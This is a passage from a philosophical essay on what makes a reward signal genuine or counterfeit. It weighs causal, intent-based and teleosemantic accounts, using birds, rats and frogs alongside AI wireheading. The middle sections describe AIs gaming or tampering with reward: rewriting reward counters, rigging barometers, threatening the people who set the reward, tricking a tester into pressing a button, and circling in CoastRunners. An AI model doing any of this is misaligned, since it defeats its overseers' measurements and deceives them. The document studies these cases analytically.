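The electrode is a harder case because current acts directly on the neurons and would still set off the signal if the bird stopped responding to food. The signal therefore has a cause that doesn't depend on food, so food fails the second condition, as does sweetness for the same reason. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised this objection to Fodor's theory in general, since a well-placed electrode could probably trigger almost any brain state. If they are right, the mere possibility of such an electrode means that the signal never stood for food, so the electrode doesn't produce a false signal of food.

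It is also unclear why the dependence should run one way. The obvious explanation, that people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes that the thought already means "dog". We make the same kind of assumption if we say that the glass bead works only because the bird's signal is really for food.

Robert Rupert's "best test" theory holds that a state refers to the natural kind that most dependably triggers it in an animal's actual life. Most birds never encounter an electrode, so the mere possibility of one doesn't affect what their signals stand for. For a laboratory rat, however, current might set off the signal more dependably than any food. Rupert could reply that electrodes are not a natural kind, but it isn't obvious that nourishing things are one either.

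### A signal that is always wrong

Suppose a captive bird gets all its nourishment from a tasteless mash, and the sweet pellets it eats never contain any. If reward stands for nourishment, each pellet has brought a counterfeit reward. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that tracking theories have difficulty with errors like this, where a creature gets something wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici's main example is colour. If nothing really had a colour, everyone who sees a ripe tomato as red would be making the same mistake.

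On a tracking theory, a state stands for whatever it tracks when conditions are good, so a false state must be explained by some further fault, such as bad light or a damaged nerve. But a state might be false every time and have no other fault. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, suggests that our sense of heaviness could be an example. We may experience weight as a property an object has in itself, and so expect a rock that is hard to lift on Earth to be hard to lift on the Moon. But weight also depends on what planet or moon the rock is on. The experience would then always be false, but it would still help people recognise objects and tell them apart.

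Artiga's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* defends a family of tracking theories in which what a state represents depends on its evolutionary history. These theories allow for frequent error. Cockroaches run from sudden puffs of air, though most of the puffs probably don't come from predators. The response still represents a predator, because it evolved where the puffs sometimes did come from predators. A toad raised in a laboratory might spend its life snapping at food pellets and be wrong every time, because toads evolved to snap at flies.

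Mendelovici and Artiga agree that such errors don't last forever on these theories. If the pellets fed toads for enough generations, selection would eventually make the toads' brain states represent pellets. The toads would stop being wrong without any change in how their brains work. Artiga replies that this could take centuries, and that the theory excludes only the case where a state evolved because of one thing but represents another. Since the theory equates what a state represents with what it evolved in response to, Artiga regards this exclusion as a restatement of the theory, not an objection to it. Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even when it only restates the theory, as with a theory on which everything you imagine is true.

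Artiga's reply helps with the captive bird only if we consider the bird's ancestors. Nothing in the bird's own life connects sweet pellets with nourishment, so if we look only at causes within that life, its signal tracks sweetness and the empty pellets are genuine rewards. They become counterfeit when we add that sweet food nourished its ancestors, but then we are relying on what the signal evolved to do, which is the basis of the function account.

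### Rewards that work through representation

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire offers another way to say which route is the right one. Philosophers often explain wanting something as being disposed to bring it about, but Arpaly and Schroeder explain it through reward. As Pober (2024) describes their theory in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to want something for its own sake is to be organised so that representing it helps to produce reward signals. A thing is a reward for you if perceiving it or thinking of it drives your reward system in this way.

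Their example is Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a learning signal. He wants the smile, probably because it shows approval, which he wants for its own sake.

Suppose the partner was smiling at someone behind Juan. Juan's reward came by the right route, since a representation of approval produced it, but the representation was false. If an experimenter had produced the reward with an electrode, no representation of approval would have been involved. Both rewards seem counterfeit, but for different reasons, and the simpler causal account does not distinguish them. Arpaly and Schroeder's view also places the mistake outside the signal for reward received. That signal can't misrepresent how much reward Juan is getting, because it is what makes something a reward for him, so any falsehood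 has to be in the perception or thought that produced it.

Pober revises the theory by linking desire to the reward an animal's brain predicts. Desire has to move us before we get what we want, and the reward itself arrives only afterward. Pober imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Homer buys one as an adult, his mouth waters, and he finds it far too sweet. The original theory implies that Homer didn't want the bar, because it brought no reward, while Pober's implies that he wanted it but predicted the reward wrongly.

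This version allows for error, since predictions can be false, but not for the kind of error that makes an association counterfeit. A rat that has learned to expect reward from a lever wired to an electrode gets the reward it expects, and so does a bird that pecks at glass beads while an experimenter triggers its reward signal.

The theory also doesn't settle whether a bird that tastes an empty pellet represents sweetness or food. We have some independent idea of what Juan is thinking about, because he could tell us that he wants approval. With the bird, we face the disjunction problem again, because we have to work out which of several causes its brain state represents.

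### The weather machine and its barometers

Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. It might rewrite its own reward counter, alter the wire leading into it, or threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire. It might take over the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. The AI might also fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. Armstrong calls this a failure too, but doubts that it is wireheading, because the pressure really would rise.

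Armstrong's definition starts with a goal, which may be unstated. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people meant to measure the goal, and the channel then stops measuring it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. A barometer is a narrow channel because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere, but the carbon dioxide plan changes the atmosphere itself.

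The narrowness matters because Armstrong thinks Heinisch's definition, based on the gap between true and substitute utility, is too broad. It would include almost any case where someone pursues a measure at the expense of what it measures. Teachers who drill their pupils for a test do this, but Armstrong doesn't usually call it wireheading, because teachers would use drilling and memorising anyway.

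The line between wireheading and legitimate behavior is not sharp. If the domes grew and merged until one dome covered the planet, pumping in air would simply be a way to raise the air pressure. In another unclear case, an AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners steered in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly to raise its score instead of finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, since hitting targets is much of what the game involves. The same trick in a richer game, such as the city-building game SimCity, would look more like wireheading, because the score there is meant to reflect many different achievements.

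The small domes are a useful test of the causal account because their barometers work properly. The air in each dome is at high pressure, and it raises the reading by the normal route. The barometers track the pressure around them, just as the bird's tongue tracks the sweetness of an empty pellet. Tracking fails only if the target is the pressure of the whole atmosphere. In the carbon dioxide case, the barometers track that too. On the causal account, the AI has then earned a genuine reward for raising air pressure, even though its builders wanted better weather and the air is now unbreathable.

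Tom Everitt, commenting on Armstrong's post, prefers to classify the cases without the word "wireheading". Everitt's broadest category is reward hacking, in which the observed reward differs from the true reward. Like the guide *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Everitt then separates gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes its reward, from tampering, in which the agent changes the process itself. Tampering can include changing the preferences of a user who gives the agent feedback. The robot that covers its camera is tampering with its observations. Everitt suggests that Armstrong's definition amounts to "tampering with goal measurement".

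These categories make it clearer what the agent did, but they depend on where we draw the line between the measuring process and the rest of the world. An AI that builds domes is tampering if the air around a barometer is part of the process, but if that air is part of the weather, the AI has left the process alone and is gaming a badly chosen measure. Everitt's division also takes the true reward as given, much as Armstrong takes the goal as given. Armstrong accepts that an AI that took control of a measurement would not be wireheading if the measurement were all we cared about, as it might be if two AIs were competing for the higher score in a game.

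A mercury thermometer has the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the height of the mercury depends on atmospheric pressure as well as temperature, so people could use the same tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. If the room warms up while the pressure stays the same, the mercury rises, which is a correct reading of the temperature but a false reading of the pressure, even though the rise has a single cause. We can use tracking to tell good readings from bad ones only after we choose what the tube should measure, and we have to make the same choice for a reward signal.

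## The intent account: the designer decides what the reward stands for

A thermometer seems to measure temperature rather than air pressure because its maker marked the tube in degrees. On the intent account, a reward signal similarly gets its target property from what the learner's designer meant it to stand for. The reward is genuine when the learner has brought that thing about and counterfeit when it hasn't, as with the mechanical bird's bottle caps.

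### The tester and the inspector

Armstrong argued for a view like this in an earlier post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019). In his example, an AI's reward depends entirely on a button, which a person presses if the AI seems to be behaving well. The AI tricks the person into pressing it. If the AI's builders invited the person to help test it, this looks like a clear case of wireheading. If the person is instead a meddlesome government inspector, and the builders want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the AI has done just what they wanted.

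We can set out the argument like this:

1. When the AI tricks the tester, it is wireheading.
2. When the AI tricks the inspector, it isn't.
3. The AI has the same software and does the same thing in both cases.
4. The only remaining difference that could matter is what the builders want.

It follows that whether the AI is wireheading depends on what its builders want.

A critic could deny premise 1 by defining wireheading more narrowly. Avturchin, a commenter on Armstrong's post, suggested that an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to set its own reward to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it. Tricking a tester wouldn't count as wireheading. Armstrong replied that even this definition needs the extra assumption that a maximum reward isn't what we want.

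Premise 2 is false if wireheading depends only on how the agent gets its reward. Hibbard compares Olds and Milner's rat to a program with a "delusion box", a device that alters what the program observes. In both cases an action raises the agent's reward, and Hibbard makes the comparison without mentioning what anyone wanted. By a similar standard, the AI wireheads with the inspector as well as the tester.

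Other critics could object to combining the first two premises. AISafety.info defines wireheading by the agent's own goals. If the AI's software determines those goals, the AI has the same goals in both cases, so either both cases should count as wireheading or neither should.

Premise 4 has a further problem, because what the builders want to happen can differ from what they set up the reward to stand for. Suppose they install the button for testers, and an inspector turns up unannounced. The AI tricks the inspector into pressing it, and the builders are delighted. But they had still meant a press to indicate good behaviour, and this press indicated good behaviour that never happened. Similarly, a shopkeeper may be glad to have given a robber forged notes, but the notes are still forged. Armstrong's verdict on the inspector is more convincing if the builders set up the reward to get rid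 of inspectors. So the relevant intention should be about the reward, and not just about how things turn out.

### Working back from the reward to the intention

The machine contains the reward function that the designer wrote but not the designer's intention, which the function may express badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as a definition of it.

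In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she trains it to recognise those and bases its reward on them. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector gives a meaningless answer, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot, so her choice of reward is not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

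The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(written reward | intention) ∝ exp(β × U)

U is how well the robot would do in training, judged by what the designer intended, if it followed the written reward. β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the designer picks the written reward at random, so we learn nothing from it about the intention.

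Suppose the mechanical bird's training garden has ripe red berries and unripe green ones, but no bottle caps. The bird gathers ten objects a day. The engineer could have written a reward of 1 for each red object or 1 for each green object, and chose red. The engineer may want ripe berries for jam, or anything red for a collage. Either way, a day under the red reward is worth 10 and a day under the green reward is worth 0. With β = 0.2, the probability that the engineer writes the red reward is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, with either intention. If we thought the two intentions equally likely before we saw the reward, we should still think so.

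The written reward does make some intentions less likely. An engineer who wanted unripe berries for chutney would have written the red reward only 12% of the time. If we start with a probability of one third for each intention, we end with 47% for jam, 47% for the collage and 6% for chutney. A higher β would make chutney even less likely, but jam and the collage would remain equally likely, because nothing in the garden distinguishes them.

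The bird now moves to a yard with three ripe berries at one end and eight bottle caps at the other, and has time to visit only one end. Leaving out chutney, the two trips are worth:

| | Three ripe berries | Eight bottle caps |
|---|---|---|
| If the engineer wants ripe berries | 3 | 0 |
| If the engineer wants anything red | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 3 | 4 |
| Worst case | 3 | 0 |

A bird that took its reward literally would fetch the caps, as would one that averaged over the two intentions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot choose the plan with the best worst case, and a bird that did the same would go for the berries. The reward for berries is genuine whichever intention the engineer had, while the reward for caps is genuine only if the engineer wanted the collage.

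They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of squares where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test map was 5% lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when they had no lava detector. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A literal robot could mistake the lava for its goal, while a robot that treated the reward as evidence went to a target that both sensors recognised.

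The caution that makes a robot avoid unfamiliar lava will also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if the designer's real intention isn't among the candidates. For example, if we had never thought of jam, the bird would have had no reason to avoid the caps.

A designer may also see things that the agent can't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical account of when rewards can express a designer's preferences, lets rewards depend on observations that only the designer makes. A berry and a bottle cap could then look identical to the bird and still deserve different rewards. This gives the intent account a clear meaning for "true reward". But inverse reward design assumes that the designer's intention is the right standard, so we need a separate reason to accept it.

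### Fire escapes and other artefacts

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about what gives an object such as a hammer or a plate its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* arranges their theories by how much importance each gives to people's intentions. Karen Neander holds that designers give an object a function as soon as they choose it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. On her view, even someone who bangs in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel that function. Beth Preston holds that an object's proper function comes from its history. Plates are for food because people kept making plates that held food well. A plate can also catch the water under a flowerpot, but that isn't its proper function.

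Neander's approach makes functions rather easy to create. Preston asks why a user's purpose shouldn't also be enough to create a function if a designer's is. The shoe would then be as much for hammering as for walking. Rewards raise the same problem. Suppose the engineer builds the bird to gather berries, and a gardener buys it to pick up red litter. The bottle caps are then counterfeit by the engineer's intention but genuine by the gardener's.

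Preston's approach has trouble with new inventions. The first mechanical bird has no predecessors, so it has no proper function, and no reward it received could be counterfeit. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) explains that in Parsons and Carlson's version, an artefact's function is whatever made earlier ones succeed in the marketplace, regardless of what the designer intended. A bird of a kind that nobody had ever sold would also have no function.

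In *Of marigold beer*, Preston (2003) suggests that no theory of function may be able to do everything philosophers want. Theories based on intention don't properly separate a thing's function from its accidental uses, and theories based on reproduction don't give functions to new things. Preston would rather deny functions to new things than lose the social side of what artefacts are for. That seems a serious drawback for a theory of reward, since engineers often write rewards for machines that nobody has built before.

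Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, uses fire escapes to defend the view that intention determines function. In nineteenth-century New York, tenants used them to store belongings, dry washing and sleep outdoors. Many were so flimsy or cluttered that people could hardly have escaped down them. But builders kept adding them because the law required a way out of a fire, and providing one remained their function. If Bamford is right, a reward intended to stand for berries can do so even if the bird has only ever received it for bottle caps. The intent account therefore allows for a signal that is always wrong, which was a problem for the causal account.

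A designer's intention may still need some justification. Suppose an engineer connects the bird's reward to a random number generator and hopes that it will keep track of berries. By Neander's standard, this hope is enough to make the reward stand for berries. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, require more. They tie a thing's function to a "use plan", a series of actions by which someone intends to reach a goal using the thing. People who assign the function must be able to justify believing that the thing can do its part, and they must have passed on the plan or received it from its designer. The engineer fails this test because nothing justifies a belief that random numbers track berries.

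On this theory, a thing's function depends on someone's plan for it. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller when someone takes it for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes it to prevent clots. This fits Armstrong's button well, because the builders could have one plan for testers and another for inspectors.

### No designer, or too many

Animals are the most obvious difficulty for the intent account. Preston points out in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype* that unless there is a creator god, no agent intended biological organs to have their functions. The same is true of a wild bird's reward signal. If only a designer can give a reward its target property, then a bird that starves while eating glass beads has received no counterfeit rewards.

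People often put evolution in the designer's place. According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, organisms are able to fake their reward signals, but evolution shapes them not to. Gordon Seidoh Worley, another commenter on Armstrong's post, argues that heroin addicts are wireheading from an evolutionary perspective, even though they feel they are getting what they want. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts sometimes want not to take the drug, and admitted to doing much the same with the news. But evolution has no wants or plans, so talk of its intentions is a metaphor. If we replace the metaphor with a claim about natural selection, we move to the function account.

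Laboratory animals do have someone arranging their rewards. Olds wanted to find out what the current would make a rat do. If he counts as the designer, the rat's association with the lever is genuine, because the current was the reward he meant to give. Nobody designed the rat's reward system, so if we reject Olds as the designer because he designed only the electrode, the intent account has no designer left.

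Other rewards have several designers. Suppose two engineers write the mechanical bird's reward together. One wants the bird to gather berries, and the other wants it to clear red litter off the ground. They agree on "1 for each red object" without discovering that they want different things. The reward for a red bottle cap is then counterfeit by the first engineer's intention but genuine by the second's.

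Sometimes a better design removes the conflict. Bamford describes a couple planning a house in Devon. The husband wanted to work in the living room, and his wife didn't want to look at his mess. Their architects put a low-walled workstation on a higher level, which let him see out while hiding most of his mess from her. Both doubted it would work, but after three weeks in the house they called it the best thing about the place. The engineers could likewise reward the bird for both litter and berries and have it sort them into separate baskets.

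That would settle what later rewards stand for, but not what the earlier ones stood for. If one engineer had the authority to decide, we could go by that engineer's intention. If the two engineers had equal authority, the most we can say is that a ripe berry was genuine by both intentions and a bottle cap by only one.

### What nobody thought about

Alice formed no intention about lava because it didn't occur to her that there might be any. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the original method, describes the true reward as something the designer knows implicitly. That seems fair here, since Alice would have said no at once if we had asked her whether her robot should drive into lava.

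Bamford makes a similar allowance for design briefs, the lists of what an artefact must do under the conditions its makers expect. A brief can be vague, incomplete or largely implied. A toaster's brief, for example, can leave out the requirement that the toaster not poison the toast. When an Australian consumer regulator says that products should do what people would normally expect of them, Bamford takes it to be relying on an implied brief.

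Other cases are less clear. Suppose the bird starts bringing back ripe berries from the neighbour's garden. The engineer might laugh if we ask about it at breakfast, but object if we ask after the neighbour has phoned. Inverse reward design could assign each answer a probability of 50%, as if the engineer had a settled intention that we didn't know. But if the answer depends on when we ask, there may be no such intention.

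We could appeal to what the engineer would want after learning all the facts and thinking them over. This might settle the matter, but the standard would then be an intention that nobody has ever had. Otherwise, we have to accept that some rewards are neither genuine nor counterfeit. That seems tolerable for stolen berries but more worrying for a machine that works in unfamiliar places, because most of its rewards might be neither.

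### A designer who changes their mind

Suppose the engineer really did want anything red, for the collage. The bird spends a summer learning to gather bottle caps, and every reward is genuine. In the autumn, the engineer switches the bird off and locks it in a shed, then over the winter loses interest in collage and decides that the bird should have been gathering berries for jam. The case assumes that nobody touches the bird or tells it anything, because an agent that knew its designer's intentions might learn differently. Does the bird's association between bottle caps and reward become counterfeit while the bird sits in the shed?

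A thing can change its status while staying physically the same. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, even if he is asleep at the time. Houkes and Vermaas say that an airliner becomes a museum piece once it has been taken out of service and put on display. If genuineness is a relation between the bird's reward and the engineer's purpose, it can change if either one changes.

But when the bird received the summer's rewards, they stood for red objects, and it had gathered red objects. A banknote that a central bank prints and later withdraws doesn't become a forgery, even though shops may refuse it. The bird's habit is likewise out of date, because it no longer serves the engineer's purpose. If we called it counterfeit, we could no longer distinguish a learner that got its rewards by a trick from one whose designer now wants something else.

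In the spring, the engineer switches the bird on again without changing the reward, and it collects a new bottle cap. Whether this reward is counterfeit depends on what it takes to give an existing thing a new purpose, and philosophers disagree about that too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Paul Bloom thinks flatirons would still be flatirons even if people used them all as doorstops. Hilary Kornblith thinks that once people stop using a kind of artefact as its maker intended, the users' idea of it seems decisive. Daniel Dennett also thinks users can decide what a thing is for. Bamford objects that, on this view, a spectator who escaped a burning stand by jumping over the railings would have turned the railings into an exit.

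Neander's definition of function allows a compromise. As Bamford quotes it, an artefact's function can be the purpose for which an agent designed it, put it in place or merely "retained" it. A change of mind alone wouldn't be enough to change what the reward stands for. But if the engineer thinks about the reward and keeps it running in order to get berries, it now stands for berries, and the next bottle cap brings a counterfeit reward. If the engineer has simply forgotten to update it, it still stands for red objects, and the bottle cap brings a genuine reward even though nobody wants red objects any more.

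On this version of the account, a change of mind can't turn the summer's genuine rewards into counterfeits, but it can make the next reward counterfeit even though the bird, the bottle cap and the signal haven't changed. Anyone who thinks a counterfeit reward must involve something wrong with the learner, or with the way the reward reached it, will reject the intent account for this reason. Its defenders can accept the result, but they must then explain why the distinction matters for the bird as well as the engineer.

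## The function account: what the signal was selected to indicate

The heart's function is to pump blood, even though nobody designed it, because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept animals alive long enough to breed. On the function account, a bird's reward signal has a function in the same way. Its function is to indicate nourishment, because the food that triggered it kept the bird's ancestors alive. A signal triggered by an electrode or a sweet pellet with no nutrients is therefore false, whatever the engineer or experimenter intended.

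This is a proper function, like the one Preston's approach gives to plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Neander's definition for living things. An organ's proper function is whatever earlier organs of that type did that helped the creature's ancestors pass on their genes, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Hearts make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help any creature survive, so making it isn't their function.

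### Failing at a job

A thing can have a function without performing it. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. The causal account can't allow for this, because it makes anything that sets off the reward signal liable to become part of what the signal stands for. If selection history determines what the signal stands for instead, sweetener and electrical current can set it off without it standing for either.

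A thing can also fail to perform its function when nothing is wrong with it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so. An animal can do well with a signal that is usually wrong, as with the cockroaches that run from harmless puffs of air. Papineau points out that a monkey loses only a moment by looking up at a cloud, but may die if it ignores an eagle.

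A reward signal could be false most of the time for the same reason. Suppose a peck costs a bird 1 unit of energy, a real pellet provides 20, and only one sweet pellet in ten is real. The average gain per peck is

0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1

A liking for sweetness still pays, so selection can preserve it, even though nine out of ten of the bird's reward signals are false.

### The maker of the signal and its user

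Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics. In all of them, function helps determine what a state represents, but they differ on which function matters.

Dretske developed the theory of information that the causal account drew on, and later argued that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His example is a sea bacterium that thrives away from oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which leads it down into the mud. A bar magnet held nearby may draw the bacterium up to its death. This counts as a mistake if the magnets are for finding places without oxygen, but not if they are for finding the local magnetic north.

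Dretske tried to solve this problem by appealing to learning. A creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect food doesn't depend on any one clue, so its state can stand for the food rather than the clue. In Dretske's theory, as Buckner explains it in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2021), reinforcement learning recruits a state to control behaviour because of what the state indicates, and indicating that thing becomes the state's function. The bird's visual state for red acquires its function when the bird learns to peck at red pellets.

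Buckner argues that this leaves Dretske with a dilemma. If the state must correlate perfectly with food during learning, the bird can't make mistakes until its training is over, but real learners make mistakes all the time. If a looser correlation is enough, the state will also indicate many other things, and learning won't determine which of them it has the function of indicating. The theory is also difficult to apply to reward, because reward recruits the visual state, so the reward signal must be in place before that state gets its function. Any function the reward signal has must come from somewhere else, such as evolution.

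Ruth Millikan's theory begins with two cooperating systems, one that produces a signal and one that responds to it. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash stands for danger at that place and time. More generally, selection preserved such signals because their earlier users sometimes succeeded, and a signal stands for the condition that helps explain those successes.

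The bird's senses and the circuits behind them produce the reward signal, and a learning system uses it to make the bird more likely to repeat what it has just done. This helped the bird's ancestors when the repeated actions got them fed, so on Millikan's theory the signal stands for nourishment. Millikan adds that signals belong to sets whose members match different states of the world, as a honeybee's dances vary with the direction and distance of nectar. A stronger reward signal might stand for more nourishment. In that case, a pellet with the usual sweetness but half the usual calories would be partly counterfeit.

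Millikan's theory also helps with the experimenter who sends current into a bird's brain whenever it swallows real food. The strictest causal account treated these rewards as counterfeit because they came by the wrong route, but it couldn't explain what made a route wrong. On Millikan's theory, the normal route is the one by which such signals worked when selection preserved them, and the experimenter's current doesn't use it. But the signal stands for food, and food is there, so the signal is true and the bird learns the right lesson, which seems a better verdict than calling the reward counterfeit.

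Papineau generalises the idea. Suppose a system responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and the purpose of the response is to achieve an end E. The signal represents C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. For the bird, R is the reward signal, B is repeating its action, and E is getting food. Repeating the action will bring food only if the action is a way to get it, so on this account the signal represents nourishment that the bird's own action produced. If Skinner was right about the pigeons, their reward signals were false even though the food was real, because turning in circles had done nothing to bring it.

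Neander's theory focuses on the system that produces the signal. It covers states that the senses produce, so applying it to reward stretches it a little. If earlier visual systems spread because they entered a certain state in response to red, that state represents red. But a system can't have spread because it responded to something it couldn't detect. If the bird's tongue detects sweetness and not calories, the signal it sets off represents sweetness, and the calorie-free sweet pellet is genuine.

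Neander also has an answer to the problem of nearer causes. Sweetness triggers the signal through a taste nerve, so selection favoured responding to both. But it favoured responding to the nerve as a means of responding to sweetness, not the other way round. The signal therefore stands for sweetness, even if it tracks the nerve more closely.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) starts with outcomes that a system can bring about in a range of conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the creature's own survival has helped to make stable. On his account, a state inside the system represents a condition if the correlation between them helps to explain how the system achieves such an outcome. Shea describes a simple machine that rolls along a line to a charging point, setting its speed by comparing an internal record of its position with the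 position of the charger. If noise corrupts the record and the machine stops in the wrong place, the false record explains the failure.

A bird that starves on pellets without calories fits this pattern. Reward signals used to go with calories, which helps explain how birds of its kind stayed fed. This bird is starving because the same signal is now false.

### What a prediction error stands for

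So far, the signal has been r, the reward itself, but dopamine seems closer to the prediction error. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a prediction error represents something about another representation. A 2014 blog post named after Shea's paper explains this with a price tag. Remarking that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is talking about the tag as an object, while remarking that the price is lower than last week's is talking about its content. Shea's test for meta-representation is whether a state's correctness depends on the content of another representation.

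A prediction error passes this test. Suppose a bird values red at 0.65 and then gets a reward of 1, which produces an error of 0.35. On Shea's account, the error has two kinds of content. It describes the bird's estimate as 0.35 below the current feedback, and it is also an instruction to raise the estimate in proportion, which at a learning rate of 0.1 means raising it by 0.035. The description is correct only if the bird's estimate was 0.65.

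Which signal is false depends on what each was selected to indicate. When the bird eats an empty sweet pellet, the reward signal r is 1, which is false if r stands for nourishment. The prediction error of 0.35 is still correct if it stands for the difference between the reward signal and the 0.65 the bird expected. By contrast, the blocked rats in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment had an accurate reward signal and a false prediction error.

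Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, argue instead that a prediction error represents the gap between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. Their main subject is the theory that the whole brain works by predicting its own sensory input. If we apply their account to reward, and suppose the bird was predicting nourishment, the error is also false when the bird eats an empty pellet. The bird expected 0.65 and got no nourishment, so the true error was −0.65. Learning from the true error would lower the value of red to about 0.59, but this bird raises it to about 0.69.

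Shea's argument relies on evidence that dopamine carries a prediction error about reward, which the paper calls "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for". That consensus now looks weaker. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman point to evidence that dopamine also signals errors in sensory predictions unrelated to reward. According to Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018), studies linking dopamine to errors in value might instead have detected errors about a reward's particular features.

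A more basic objection is that these errors may not represent anything. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that we can explain what an error signal does without calling it a representation, because the signal concerns only conditions close at hand. On this view, teleosemantics can't show otherwise, because it explains what a representation means only after we have assumed there is one. Some versions of teleosemantics do try to explain what makes a state a representation, but even if they fail, the reward signal can still have a function. If its function is to strengthen actions that feed the bird, it fails when it strengthens pecking at glass beads. We would then have to call the bead's reward a failure instead of a falsehood, but we could still distinguish it from the pellet's.

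### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at small dark things that move past it, many of which are flies that it eats. The brain state that sets off the tongue could stand for a fly, for food, or for a small dark moving thing. Fodor pointed out that natural selection may not favor one of these over the others. If every small dark moving thing in a pond is a fly, then snapping at small dark moving things is exactly as useful as snapping at flies. But what the state stands for affects whether the frog can make a mistake. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, it is mistaken if the state stands for flies or food, but not if the state stands for small dark moving things.

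A related problem arises even when these properties sometimes occur separately, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In Neander's example, a change in some antelopes' haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen. They can then graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so they eat better, resist disease and have more young. All these effects helped the change to spread, so any of them might be its function.

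Reward belongs to a chain in which sweet food provided calories, calories kept birds alive, and the surviving birds bred. What counts as a counterfeit depends on which of these links we take the reward signal to indicate.

| What happens | Reward stands for sweetness | Reward stands for calories | Reward stands for reproductive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird eats a sweet pellet with no calories | Genuine | Counterfeit | Counterfeit |
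| A bird eats unsweetened paste, and its calories set off the signal through the gut | Counterfeit | Genuine | Genuine, if the meal helps it breed |
| A sterile bird eats a real sweet pellet | Genuine | Genuine | Counterfeit |
| An electrode sets off the signal and there is no food | Counterfeit | Counterfeit | Counterfeit |

Papineau's theory gives a reason to reject the last column. Each part of the body has a specific function, which is roughly the most immediate thing it is supposed to do. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it has still done its job if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once there is water in the body, even if the stomach isn't working. A sterile bird's reward system has presumably done its job when the bird has eaten. It is less clear whether this reasoning stops at calories or goes all the way back to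 sweetness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about how much of the problem this reasoning solves.

On Millikan's account, the bird's reward signal would indicate calories, or something close to them. The frog's tongue-darting system is for getting food, and it succeeded in the past when the frog caught something nutritious, so the brain state behind it stands for frog food. This fits the intuition that a sweetener tricks the bird. But a meal also fails to help a frog if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the state should stand for uninfected food with no crows around. A bird's reward would then be counterfeit whenever a hawk was watching. Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries such specific information, so its visual system can't have the job of supplying it. Sweetness does usually go with calories,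 so Millikan can include calories in what the signal stands for and exclude the absence of hawks, but only by letting what the senses can detect affect what it stands for.

Neander would choose sweetness, just as she holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious. This fits mainstream theories of vision, in which the brain registers an object's visible features before anything about its usefulness. The drawback is that few things count as errors. Neander can call it a mistake when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, but not when a healthy frog snaps at a lead pellet. Electrodes and faulty nerves could likewise produce counterfeit rewards, but a sweetener couldn't, even if birds starved from eating it.

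The sweet-blind mice make Neander's choice harder to apply, because their reward system apparently responded to calories. If selection favoured that response too, Neander's reasoning suggests that the signal stands for calories when it is triggered through the gut. The same rise in dopamine would then stand for different things depending on its route.

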